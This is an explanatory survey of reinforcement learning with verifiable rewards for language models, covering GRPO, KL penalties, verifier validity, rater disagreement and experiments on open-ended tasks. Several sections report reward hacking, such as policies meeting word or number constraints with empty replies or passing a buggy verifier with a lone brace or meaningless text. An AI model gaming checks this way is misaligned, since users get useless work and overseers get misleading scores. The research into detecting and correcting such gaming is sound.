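# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards beyond mathematics and code

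## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and where verifiable rewards came from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check each output and using the result as the training signal. It has worked best in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and in code, where a program can run tests. Researchers have since tried to apply it to tasks such as captioning and summarisation, where many different outputs are good and no program can pick out the right one. Whether it works on these tasks depends a good deal on how training turns a reward into a change in the model.

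Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) gives the example of a freshly pretrained model that follows a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the model into an assistant, including reinforcement learning.

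### Imitation and trial

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses and raise the probability the model assigns to each token of those responses. This takes little compute, is stable and teaches format well, but the model learns only from what somebody wrote down. Verma fine-tuned a search agent on thousands of traces in which a person searched, found the results thin and searched again. On a real question, the agent wrote a tidy query, got mediocre results and answered without searching again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its best-known reasoning model, makes the stronger claim that human examples limit the performance of any model that learns by copying them.

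Reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts. The language model in training is the policy, and the loop runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample several outputs from the policy for each prompt.
3. Give each output a number, the reward.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more probable and outputs with low rewards less probable.
5. Start again with the adjusted policy.

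DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, repeating this loop 10,400 times with 32 questions per round and 16 outputs per question. Step 2 takes most of the time because the policy generates each output one token at a time.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, writes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one gradient. Both methods change the log-probabilities of tokens, with each token's contribution multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, people chose the text and the coefficient is always 1, while in reinforcement learning the policy wrote the text and the coefficient comes from the reward and can be negative. The source of the text matters by itself. DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned a small model on its own correct answers in two ways, once with answers from the frozen starting model and once with fresh answers from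 the model as it changed. The two runs performed about equally early on, but the run with fresh answers later did clearly better.

This kind of training can only reinforce what the policy already sometimes produces, and how much new ability it adds is unsettled. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples but not the chance that at least one sample was right, which suggests that training mostly made existing good answers more dependable. Verma similarly saw first-attempt accuracy rise by about two points while best-of-64 accuracy fell by about three. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, instead found that their models improved on competition problems at every number of samples up to 32. They started from a base model and *DeepSeekMath* from an instruction-tuned one, which may explain part of the difference.

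### The objective and the KL penalty

One formula covers most of the methods discussed here. In the notation of Yin and colleagues, with a general reward $r$, training looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big)$$

- $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $y$ is an output.
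- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability it gives to output $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, the outer one over prompts and the inner one over outputs that the policy samples.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model found unlikely.
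- $\beta$ sets the price of that drift.

The objective is to collect as much reward as possible without moving too far from the starting model. The KL penalty limits that movement because the reward is rarely exactly what the designers want. If some strange output happens to score well, the starting model would probably almost never have written it, so a model that learns to produce it often incurs a large penalty. *DeepSeekMath* describes the KL penalty as the standard remedy for over-optimisation, which is training against an imperfect reward past the point where real quality stops rising.

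Papers use very different values of $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could gradually move far from where it started. Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in their experiments, which removed the penalty.

### GRPO on four answers

A reward means little in isolation, since 0.7 could be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. The update needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in earlier work, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and takes the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt as the baseline. Each output $i$ then gets an advantage,

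$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question four times and only the first answer is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
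| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

When the reward comes only at the end, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of every token in answer 1, including clumsy or irrelevant ones, and lowers the probability of every token in the other three. This is tolerable for a short calculation, but a single number is a much coarser signal for a long essay. A clipping rule limits the size of the update. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a set range.

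For rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the success rate $p$ within the group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives them as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a success and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a failure. The rarer outcome therefore gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. With three right answers out of four, each success gets +0.58 and the one failure gets −1.73. With one right answer out of four, the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

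If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) In Verma's first run, the model could not yet produce a passing attempt, so every group had equal rewards and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

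The opposite problem appears when rewards can fall between 0 and 1. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 produce practically the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference. This hardly matters with an exact check, but if a grader's second decimal is mostly noise, it pushes the policy firmly in a random direction. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, omits the division, so close scores produce close advantages.

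### Reward models and verifiers

The training process described so far works with any source of reward. Before the term RLVR existed, the usual source was a reward model, and the method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a neural network, the reward model, to score the preferred output higher, then use its scores to train the policy. The reward model can score an output without a correct answer to compare it with, so it can score a poem or a condolence letter as readily as a proof.

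A reward model's score is an estimate of what people like, and sometimes the preferences behind it come from another model rather than from people. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the preferences in the 66,000 training pairs, judging each pair four times. The policy can find outputs that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking, and the reward then rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

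A verifier decides whether an output passes a check. In the simplest case, it extracts the final answer, compares it with a reference answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The comparison can use a fixed rule or a small language model that recognises the same answer in different wording. Yin and colleagues used a rule for competition mathematics and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for questions from many subjects. Both methods require someone to supply the reference answer beforehand, and much of ordinary conversation has none.

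### From Tülu 3 to 2026

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, a fully open recipe for post-training, also from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a checking function that returned 10 for a correct output and 0 for anything else. Earlier work had trained on matched answers in mathematics, and they described their method as a simplified form of older techniques. They added a wider set of checks and included them in a general recipe, after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They used PPO, so RLVR is a separate invention from GRPO, which concerns how the update uses the reward rather than where the reward comes from.

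Their 29,946 training prompts split exactly in half between two kinds of check:

- **Answer matching.** For 14,973 mathematics problems, from grade-school to competition level, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one.
- **Verifiable instructions.** Another 14,973 prompts joined an ordinary request to a constraint that a program can test, such as a minimum number of words. Each type of constraint had its own checking function.

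Half of the original RLVR data was outside mathematics and code. But the program checked only whether a text met its constraint, so a dull or incorrect text of the right length would have passed.

On the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, the RLVR stage raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9 to 67.3, and the score on a test of verifiable instructions from 85.0 to 86.0. In smaller trials, Lambert and colleagues got better results from the check alone than from adding a reward model's scores to it. Gains on the trained skill did not guarantee a better average over all their tests, and that average usually fell when a weak KL penalty let the policy drift far from the starting model. They also documented cases of over-optimisation on the prompts with constraints, even though the check was exact.

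The method became famous with reasoning models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that made reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks central. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest example because its reward had only two parts, one for a correct result and one for the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

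The same paper reports that R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-domain questions, so DeepSeek went back to reward models for general prompts when training the full R1 model. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training against them for longer risked reward hacking. By comparison, R1-Zero had trained against its rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. The stages differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests why people would like a checkable reward for every task.

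By 2026 developers were looking for ways to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code. *Olmo 3* extends its verifiable rewards from mathematics to general domains, and its training data includes general chat. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and rubrics for the rest. A rubric is a list of criteria against which a language model grades an output. DeepSeek replaced the older kind of reward model, which returns only a score, with the policy itself, which is trained by reinforcement learning to judge as well as to write. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also presents rubrics as the recent way to reach open-ended tasks, and notes that they depend strongly on the quality of the grader.

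Four of these open-ended tasks recur in the research. Captioning means describing an image in words, and two accurate captions of the same street scene may share almost no phrases. Summarisation means shortening a document while keeping what matters and adding nothing false, but readers disagree about what matters. In open dialogue, a conversation with no set goal, a good reply depends on who is asking and what came before. Long-form answers run to several paragraphs, and their quality depends on what they include and how they order it, as well as on whether each sentence is true.

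## What makes a reward verifiable and an open-ended output correct

Researchers often call a reward verifiable because an automatic check produces it. The word runs together three properties that a check can have separately:

- A check is *repeatable* if the same output gets the same result every time.
- It is *rule-based* if a fixed program computes the result and no language model has to judge anything.
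- It is *valid* if a pass means that the output is good, in the sense that the designers intended.

Lambert and colleagues introduced RLVR using a "deterministic function" that verifies whether an output is correct. This description combines three properties, since the check must be repeatable, follow a rule, and measure correctness. Combining them does no harm in arithmetic, but in other tasks a check can easily have some of these properties without the others. Unit tests that depend on timing follow rules but can pass on one run and fail on the next. A language model that grades essays with its randomness switched off gives more or less the same grade each time, but no rule computes that grade. A program that counts the letter q in an essay is repeatable and rule-based, but worthless as a measure of the essay's quality.

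Here is how six checks from the research compare:

| Check | Repeatable? | Rule-based? | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer to a maths problem matches the known one | Yes | Yes | The answer is right, though the reasoning may be wrong |
| Code passes its unit tests | Usually | Yes | The code works on the inputs in the tests |
| A text has at least 200 words | Yes | Yes | The text is long enough |
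| A text shares many words with a reference answer | Yes | Yes | The wording is similar |
| A language model answers a multiple-choice quiz from a caption | Only with the model's randomness off | In part | The caption supplies the facts in the questions |
| A simulated user gives a conversation a high score | Only with the model's randomness off | No | The simulated user reacted well |

Answer matching, unit tests, word counts and word overlap are all rule-based, but they differ greatly in validity. Someone who sets a maths exercise mostly wants the right number, and the program checks for that number, so the validity comes more from the choice of problem than from the program. For code, the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the reward as the fraction of test cases passed, but code can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. A text that repeats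 one word 200 times can pass a word-count check. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) notes that early systems trained on word overlap learned to write disfluent text that scored highly.

The caption quiz is a mixed case. A program marks the answers, but a language model reads the caption and chooses them, so the score still depends on a model's judgement. The simulated user's score comes entirely from a model's judgement. Mroueh sorts verifiable rewards into answer matching, code execution and constraints on the output, but also allows a language model to judge correctness when no known answer exists, so the term is already used for more than rule-based checks.

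Validity also depends on what the designers want, so a check can be valid for one purpose and not for another. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task in which an exact program can check both a decision and the reasons for it. Checking only the decision chose wrongly between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. When a single rule was left out of the exact program, the checker was still entirely rule-based but got 10.1% of 124,416 cases wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar problem in puzzles where a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often list the label of each example instead of giving the rule, which would be acceptable if the designers wanted only the labels.

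### False positives and false negatives

A check can be invalid in two ways. It gives a false positive when it passes an output that should fail, such as a maths solution in which two mistakes cancel out. It gives a false negative when it fails an output that should pass, such as an answer of 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2 and the program does not treat them as equal.

How much harm these errors do depends on whether they are random. Suppose that a check passes a good output with probability $a$ and a bad one with probability $b$, and that a share $p$ of the policy's outputs are good. The average reward is then

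$$a\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (a-b)\,p$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, this comes to $0.2 + 0.7p$. The policy still earns more reward by producing more good outputs, and the errors only weaken the signal. The same holds whenever $a - b$, which statisticians call the Youden index, is positive. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites two findings consistent with this. In one, training with up to 20% verifier noise gave results within one point of training with a noise-free verifier. In the other, noise changed how long training took but not its final result, as long as the Youden index stayed positive.

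The formula assumes that every bad output has the same chance of passing, but a bug in a checker usually lets one kind of bad output pass every time and the rest never. For that kind of output $b$ is 1, and since 1 is more than 0.9, the policy earns the most reward by producing only that kind. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into checkers for mathematics, code and structured calls to software tools. Each bug let a whole region of wrong outputs pass, and simple search methods found outputs in that region. The paper recommends attacking a checker with odd inputs before training starts.

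*Wrong the Same Way* contrasts studies in which training tolerates verifier errors with a second group that found harm. In the second group, reinforcement learning amplifies small amounts of cheating, and systematic verifier errors can delay training, stall it or make it collapse. The difference between random and systematic errors probably explains much of the conflict, though perhaps not all. One study in the first group compared leaky with hardened test suites and found that the base model already produced the wrong programs that the trained model wrote.

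Rule verifiers seem harder to exploit than model verifiers, at least in mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o as a proxy for ground truth, scoring answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. With a small model verifier that the researchers had trained for the task, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's scores after about 450 iterations. The policy had learned to pass by writing a single opening brace or a long run of meaningless text. With the rule verifier, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's scores.

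### An exact check that the policy gamed

Roitman lists the absence of reward-model error among the advantages of verifiable rewards, but notes that an output can pass without being correct. The advantage is real but narrow, because training can still go wrong when the program tests for something other than what people want, and outside mathematics this mismatch may be most of the problem.

The clearest example is Tülu 3, in which Lambert and colleagues trained a model only on requests with a testable constraint, such as a word that the reply must include. They tried KL penalties with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Under the weakest penalty, the model over-optimised against the functions that checked the constraints and, by their account, stopped producing meaningful content. This could happen even if the functions had no bugs, because the reward did not measure whether the reply answered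 the request.

Traces of the problem appear even at $\beta = 0.1$, in samples that Lambert and colleagues present as free of over-optimisation. One prompt asked for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs separated by dividers. The model wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, but nothing about a pen.

Tülu 3's $\beta$ of 0.01 is weaker than it looks next to DeepSeek-R1's 0.001, because Tülu 3 gave a reward of 10 for a pass where most systems give 1. In the training objective, that is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.001 with a reward of 1, though the comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards before using them. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some researchers drop the penalty when the reward is verifiable. Dropping it is probably safer for competition mathematics, where a strange text rarely happens to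 end in the right number, than for a constraint that strange texts can easily meet.

Newer models show the same weakness. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on IFBench, a benchmark of requests with constraints that a program can check. Three language models separately rated how well each reply answered the request, on a scale from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which got full credit from the program but 2.00 from the judges. The frontier models that met more constraints tended to answer the requests less well.

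Yoon and colleagues then trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations, using the constraint check as the reward. On average, the constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The quality scores come from a language model and are also a proxy, but five digits in place of an explanation is clearly a poor answer. The training did not carry over well to broader instructions either. On three benchmarks that use rubrics, the models scored higher than before training in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

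Quality can fall in this way without the policy inventing any new trick. For rewards of 0 and 1, Mroueh derives the best policy at each round of a simplified GRPO, without clipping. That policy multiplies the starting model's probability for every passing output by one common factor, and for every failing output by a smaller one. The proportions among the passing outputs therefore stay as they were. Suppose that a starting model writes 100 replies to a request with an awkward constraint:

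| Kind of reply | Before training | After training removes the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer that breaks the constraint | 80 | 0 |
| Full answer that meets the constraint | 10 | 50 |
| Near-empty reply that meets the constraint | 10 | 50 |

The pass rate rises from 20% to 100%, while the share of full answers falls from 90% to 50%. The share of replies that are both full and compliant rises from 10% to 50%, so whether the policy got worse depends on how much the user cared about the constraint. Mroueh proves that the pass rate settles above the starting model's for any check that returns 0 or 1, even if a pass means little.

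Yoon and colleagues write the missing part as a formula. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a reply $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the probability that the reply meets the constraint, which the program supplies. The reward omits the second term, the probability of the reply given the request alone. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded this probability directly, the policy wrote repetitive text, to which language models assign very high probability. They had more success with a small fixed bonus for replies whose probability fell within a range, which they set from the starting model's own replies. Answer quality then held at 4.59, but the constraint score reached only 34.64.

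### When no program can say what is correct

All of this assumes that an output is either good or not, and that the check may fail to detect which. That assumption needs closer examination for open-ended tasks, where a program may be unable to return a trustworthy 1 or 0 for three different reasons.

Sometimes an answer exists but nobody knows it, such as the number of fish in a lake today. Sometimes the answer takes a lot of work to check. Every factual claim in a ten-page report on drug interactions is true or false, but a specialist could need a week to establish which. And sometimes the task has no single answer, as with a caption, a wedding toast or a letter of condolence. More research would settle the first two cases but not the third.

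Most long-form tasks mix these situations. A medical answer contains claims that are true or false, along with choices about what to mention first and how much to worry the patient. A reward might score the claims accurately but be no use for judging the choices.

### Three summaries of one news item

An invented news item makes the difficulties easier to see:

The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close Mill Road bridge to cars from 3 March, for repairs that it expects to take nine months. In November, engineers found corrosion in two of the bridge's six supports. Buses 12 and 40 will take a detour that adds about 15 minutes. The work will cost £4.2 million, and the council has yet to find £1.1 million of it.

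Here are three summaries:

- **A.** Mill Road bridge closes to cars on 3 March for about nine months. Buses 12 and 40 will take 15 minutes longer.
- **B.** The council voted 7–4 for a £4.2 million bridge repair, with £1.1 million still unfunded.
- **C.** Corrosion in two of six supports will close Mill Road bridge to cars for nine months.

All three summaries are short and broadly accurate, but they have little in common beyond the bridge. This shows the first difficulty, which is that **many outputs are acceptable**. A theorem can also have many proofs, but a checker that goes through them line by line will accept every valid one. The problem arises when the check compares an output with a single example. If an editor had written summary A as the reference answer, summary B would score badly even though nothing is wrong with it.

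The second difficulty is that **qualities trade off**. A summary with the date, the buses, the cost, the vote and the corrosion would leave less out but be nearly as long as the article. Suppose it scores 0.9 for coverage and 0.4 for brevity, while A scores 0.5 and 0.9. The long version wins if coverage carries more than five ninths of the total weight, and otherwise A does. No fact about the bridge determines what that weight should be. Favoring brevity can also reduce accuracy. Summary C saves a word or two by stating nine months as a certainty, when the council only expects it.

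The third is **dependence on reader and purpose**. Three people might reasonably rank the summaries like this:

| Reader | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger on bus 12 | A | C | B |
| A taxpayer who follows the council's budget | B | A | C |
| A parent who wonders whether the bridge was safe | C | B | A |

The fourth difficulty is **disagreement between raters**, which adding more readers does not necessarily resolve. Two of these three people prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A, so majority voting yields no best summary. A reward model that gives each summary one number cannot reproduce these votes, because it would have to score A above C, C above B and B above A. Gehrmann argues more generally that no single objective number can represent the value of a generated text.

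Some of this disagreement would go away if the prompt said who the summary was for. If it said "for bus passengers", most people would probably choose A. But two passengers could still disagree about whether the summary should include the reason for the closure.

### How often human raters agree

Human raters agree less than one might expect, even on narrow questions. Gehrmann cites 73% agreement on whether a summary is supported by its source article, a yes-or-no question in SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgements in several languages. Two raters answering by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. This question is about as factual as a question about a summary can be, so agreement on which summary is better overall could well be lower.

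Gehrmann asked several language models the same question about part of the same collection. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time, but the models he tested matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time, roughly as often as people match one another. Two models can therefore agree and both be wrong. Gehrmann suspects that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to similar features of the text.

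In HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, physicians decide whether a reply meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had just two graders. Chance could account for much of this agreement, because the physicians passed 77% of the cases overall, and two people who said yes at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65%. HealthBench's own figures for agreement between physicians, which Borgohain and Mariathas quote, run from 55% to 75%. They may be lower because they were scored differently.

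Physician identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, so differences in strictness between physicians explain little of it. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies but disagreed on borderline ones.

Borgohain and Mariathas also used labels that a separate group of physicians had attached to some of the conversations:

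| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians agreed as often on questions that medicine cannot settle as on straightforward ones, perhaps because they could all recognise that a reply should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed about twice as often when they did not know enough about the patient. The bridge example also lacked necessary context, because it did not specify the reader. The effect is clear but small, since the labels for these kinds of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

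A low rate of agreement does not prove that a task has no single answer. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline category, repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Each pathologist saw the same tissue both times, so differences in taste or purpose can hardly be the main explanation. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement there may also come from individual physicians being inconsistent.

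### A judge with unlimited time and knowledge

One way to separate these difficulties is to ask how much would still be open to argument if a judge had unlimited time and knew every relevant fact, including how any person would react to any text.

If a judge can check every line of a proof without error, very little about the proof's validity is left to dispute. Either each step follows from the ones before it or some step does not, so any other judge with the same ability would reach the same verdict. There are no false positives or false negatives, and a valid proof in an unfamiliar style passes as easily as one from a textbook. People could still disagree about which of two valid proofs is more elegant, but a reward for validity does not need to settle that.

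Suppose a woman's brother has died, and a friend wants help replying to her message. The judge would be a great help here too. It knows whether she wants company or wants to be left alone, whether she would welcome a joke about her brother, and which familiar phrase she has already heard six times this week. It can reject a reply that gets his name wrong, and plenty of others that would hurt her. Much of the disagreement among human raters arises because they lack this sort of information, all of which the judge has.

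Suppose a judge can predict exactly how each reply would affect a grieving woman. Several very different replies would probably be acceptable, and training can give them all the same high reward. But one of them might comfort her more tonight, while another, more honest about how long grief lasts, might help her more in the spring. The judge's predictions don't determine how much weight to give each effect, and the woman might not know either if the judge asked her.

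## The argument for extending verifiable rewards to open-ended tasks

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, but a reward can be useful without settling every question about quality. The case for extending RLVR to them rests on four premises:

1. RLVR produces gains in mathematics and code that other training does not.
2. Those gains do not carry over to open-ended tasks.
3. The alternatives are worse, because imitation cannot do better than its examples, and reward models are expensive and easy to exploit.
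4. It is possible to build a check for open-ended tasks that is about as hard to fool as an answer key.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Huawei, makes roughly this whole argument and then offers its own check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) agrees that the gains do not carry over, but concludes that developers should train on ordinary chat requests with a reward model, in effect rejecting premise 3.

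Premise 4 is the contested one. Researchers have proposed checking outputs by comparing them with a reference answer, quizzing a reader on a caption, scoring a summary, simulating a user or applying a rubric. Each method needs its own evidence. The first three premises get less scrutiny, but existing experiments can test them.

### One recipe, different prompts and rewards

An ordinary RLVR model and an ordinary RLHF model differ in both their prompts and their reward, so comparing them does not show which one matters. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using the same optimiser (PPO) and 5,000 prompts in every run. Each run took about three hours on eight GPUs. The prompts came from three pools:

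- competition mathematics problems
- questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering
- open-ended chat requests, of which only 4.4% concerned mathematics or statistics

The reward came from either a verifier or an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

Two of the tests, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems), have checkable answers. The other two are open-ended. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the policy's responses to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is the policy's win rate, corrected for length. Arena-Hard works similarly, but uses 500 prompts and compares the policy with an older GPT-4.

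| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Rule verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Model verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
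| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH500, neither the prompts nor the reward made much difference. Training on chat requests with a reward model gave a score of 79.2, compared with 79.8 for RLVR on mathematics. This weakens premise 1, because a method with no answer key produced almost the same gain.

The choice of reward and the choice of prompts both mattered on the open-ended tests. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were maths problems, but 12.7 points when they came from many subjects. Responses to a competition problem probably differ little in ways that a reward model could usefully score. More verifiable data did not help. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3. These results partly support premise 2, because RLVR on mathematics raised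 the open-ended scores but left them far below those of the best run. They count against premise 3, because the best run used a reward model.

RLVR may still work better on the hardest problems. It averaged 14.3 on the 2024 to 2026 AIME exams, against 11.7 for the chat run. But when Yin and colleagues repeated one of their other configurations with a new random seed, its AIME score moved by 1.5 points, so the lead is uncertain. Their best 4B result on MATH500, 83.2, came from training on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model. The model may have learned somewhat different things from the two rewards, although it also had twice as much training.

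All the open-ended scores come from model judges, mainly Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models again, RLVR on mathematics scored 8.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and the chat run scored 21.9. The three models ranked in the same order, but the gap between these two shrank from 31 points to 13. A reward model and a judge may also share preferences that people do not have, such as favoring long or heavily formatted answers. Length and formatting explain little of the gap here, since the chat run still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for both, but other shared preferences could still affect the scores.

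### How much carries over

Other experiments allow a similar comparison. Yin and colleagues repeated their main runs on a larger Qwen model and on a Llama model from Meta. In the table below, the Qwen2.5-7B scores come from Bhaskar and colleagues, who tested their own chat-trained model and another group's maths-trained model. The Qwen2.5-3B scores, from Jiang and colleagues, are averages over five open-ended benchmarks. All the other scores are from AlpacaEval 2.

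| Starting model | Before | After RLVR on maths | After training on open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 4.5 | 35.4 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 9.6 | 22.6 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 |

For the four base models, RLVR on mathematics still produced 43% to 62% of the gain from training on open-ended prompts, even though it never rewarded good conversation. For the Llama model, which already followed instructions, it produced 17%.

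A likely reason is that base models have more basic things to learn. On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B-Base hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of prompts, which suggests that it often failed to stop. After RLVR on mathematics, this fell to 3.2%. Training on almost any prompts can teach a model to answer the question and then stop, which the Llama model could already do. Developers usually apply RLVR after supervised fine-tuning, so the Llama result may be the better guide to practice. Premise 2 looks nearly right in that case, though the evidence comes from a single model with 3 billion parameters.

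Bhaskar and colleagues also point to weak chat scores from DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. Those models learned by imitating R1's outputs, so their scores are poor evidence about RLVR itself.

### Are the alternatives worse?

Imitation produced very different results in two of these papers. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned their base model on 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 4.3 to 2.6. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 responses written by GPT-4o-mini, and its open-ended average rose from 9.6 to 26.7, higher than RLVR on mathematics achieved. With 100,000 responses, the average reached 30.5. Their own reinforcement learning method scored 31.1 using 10,000 prompts, which they describe as substantially better than imitation with ten times the data. The method did use far fewer prompts, but its score was only 0.6 points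 higher.

The quality of the examples clearly matters, but examples from a stronger writer do not always produce a better model. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 outputs from their own trained 3B model. It scored 29.2, compared with 26.7 after fine-tuning on the same number of responses from GPT-4o-mini, which is presumably the stronger writer. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself.

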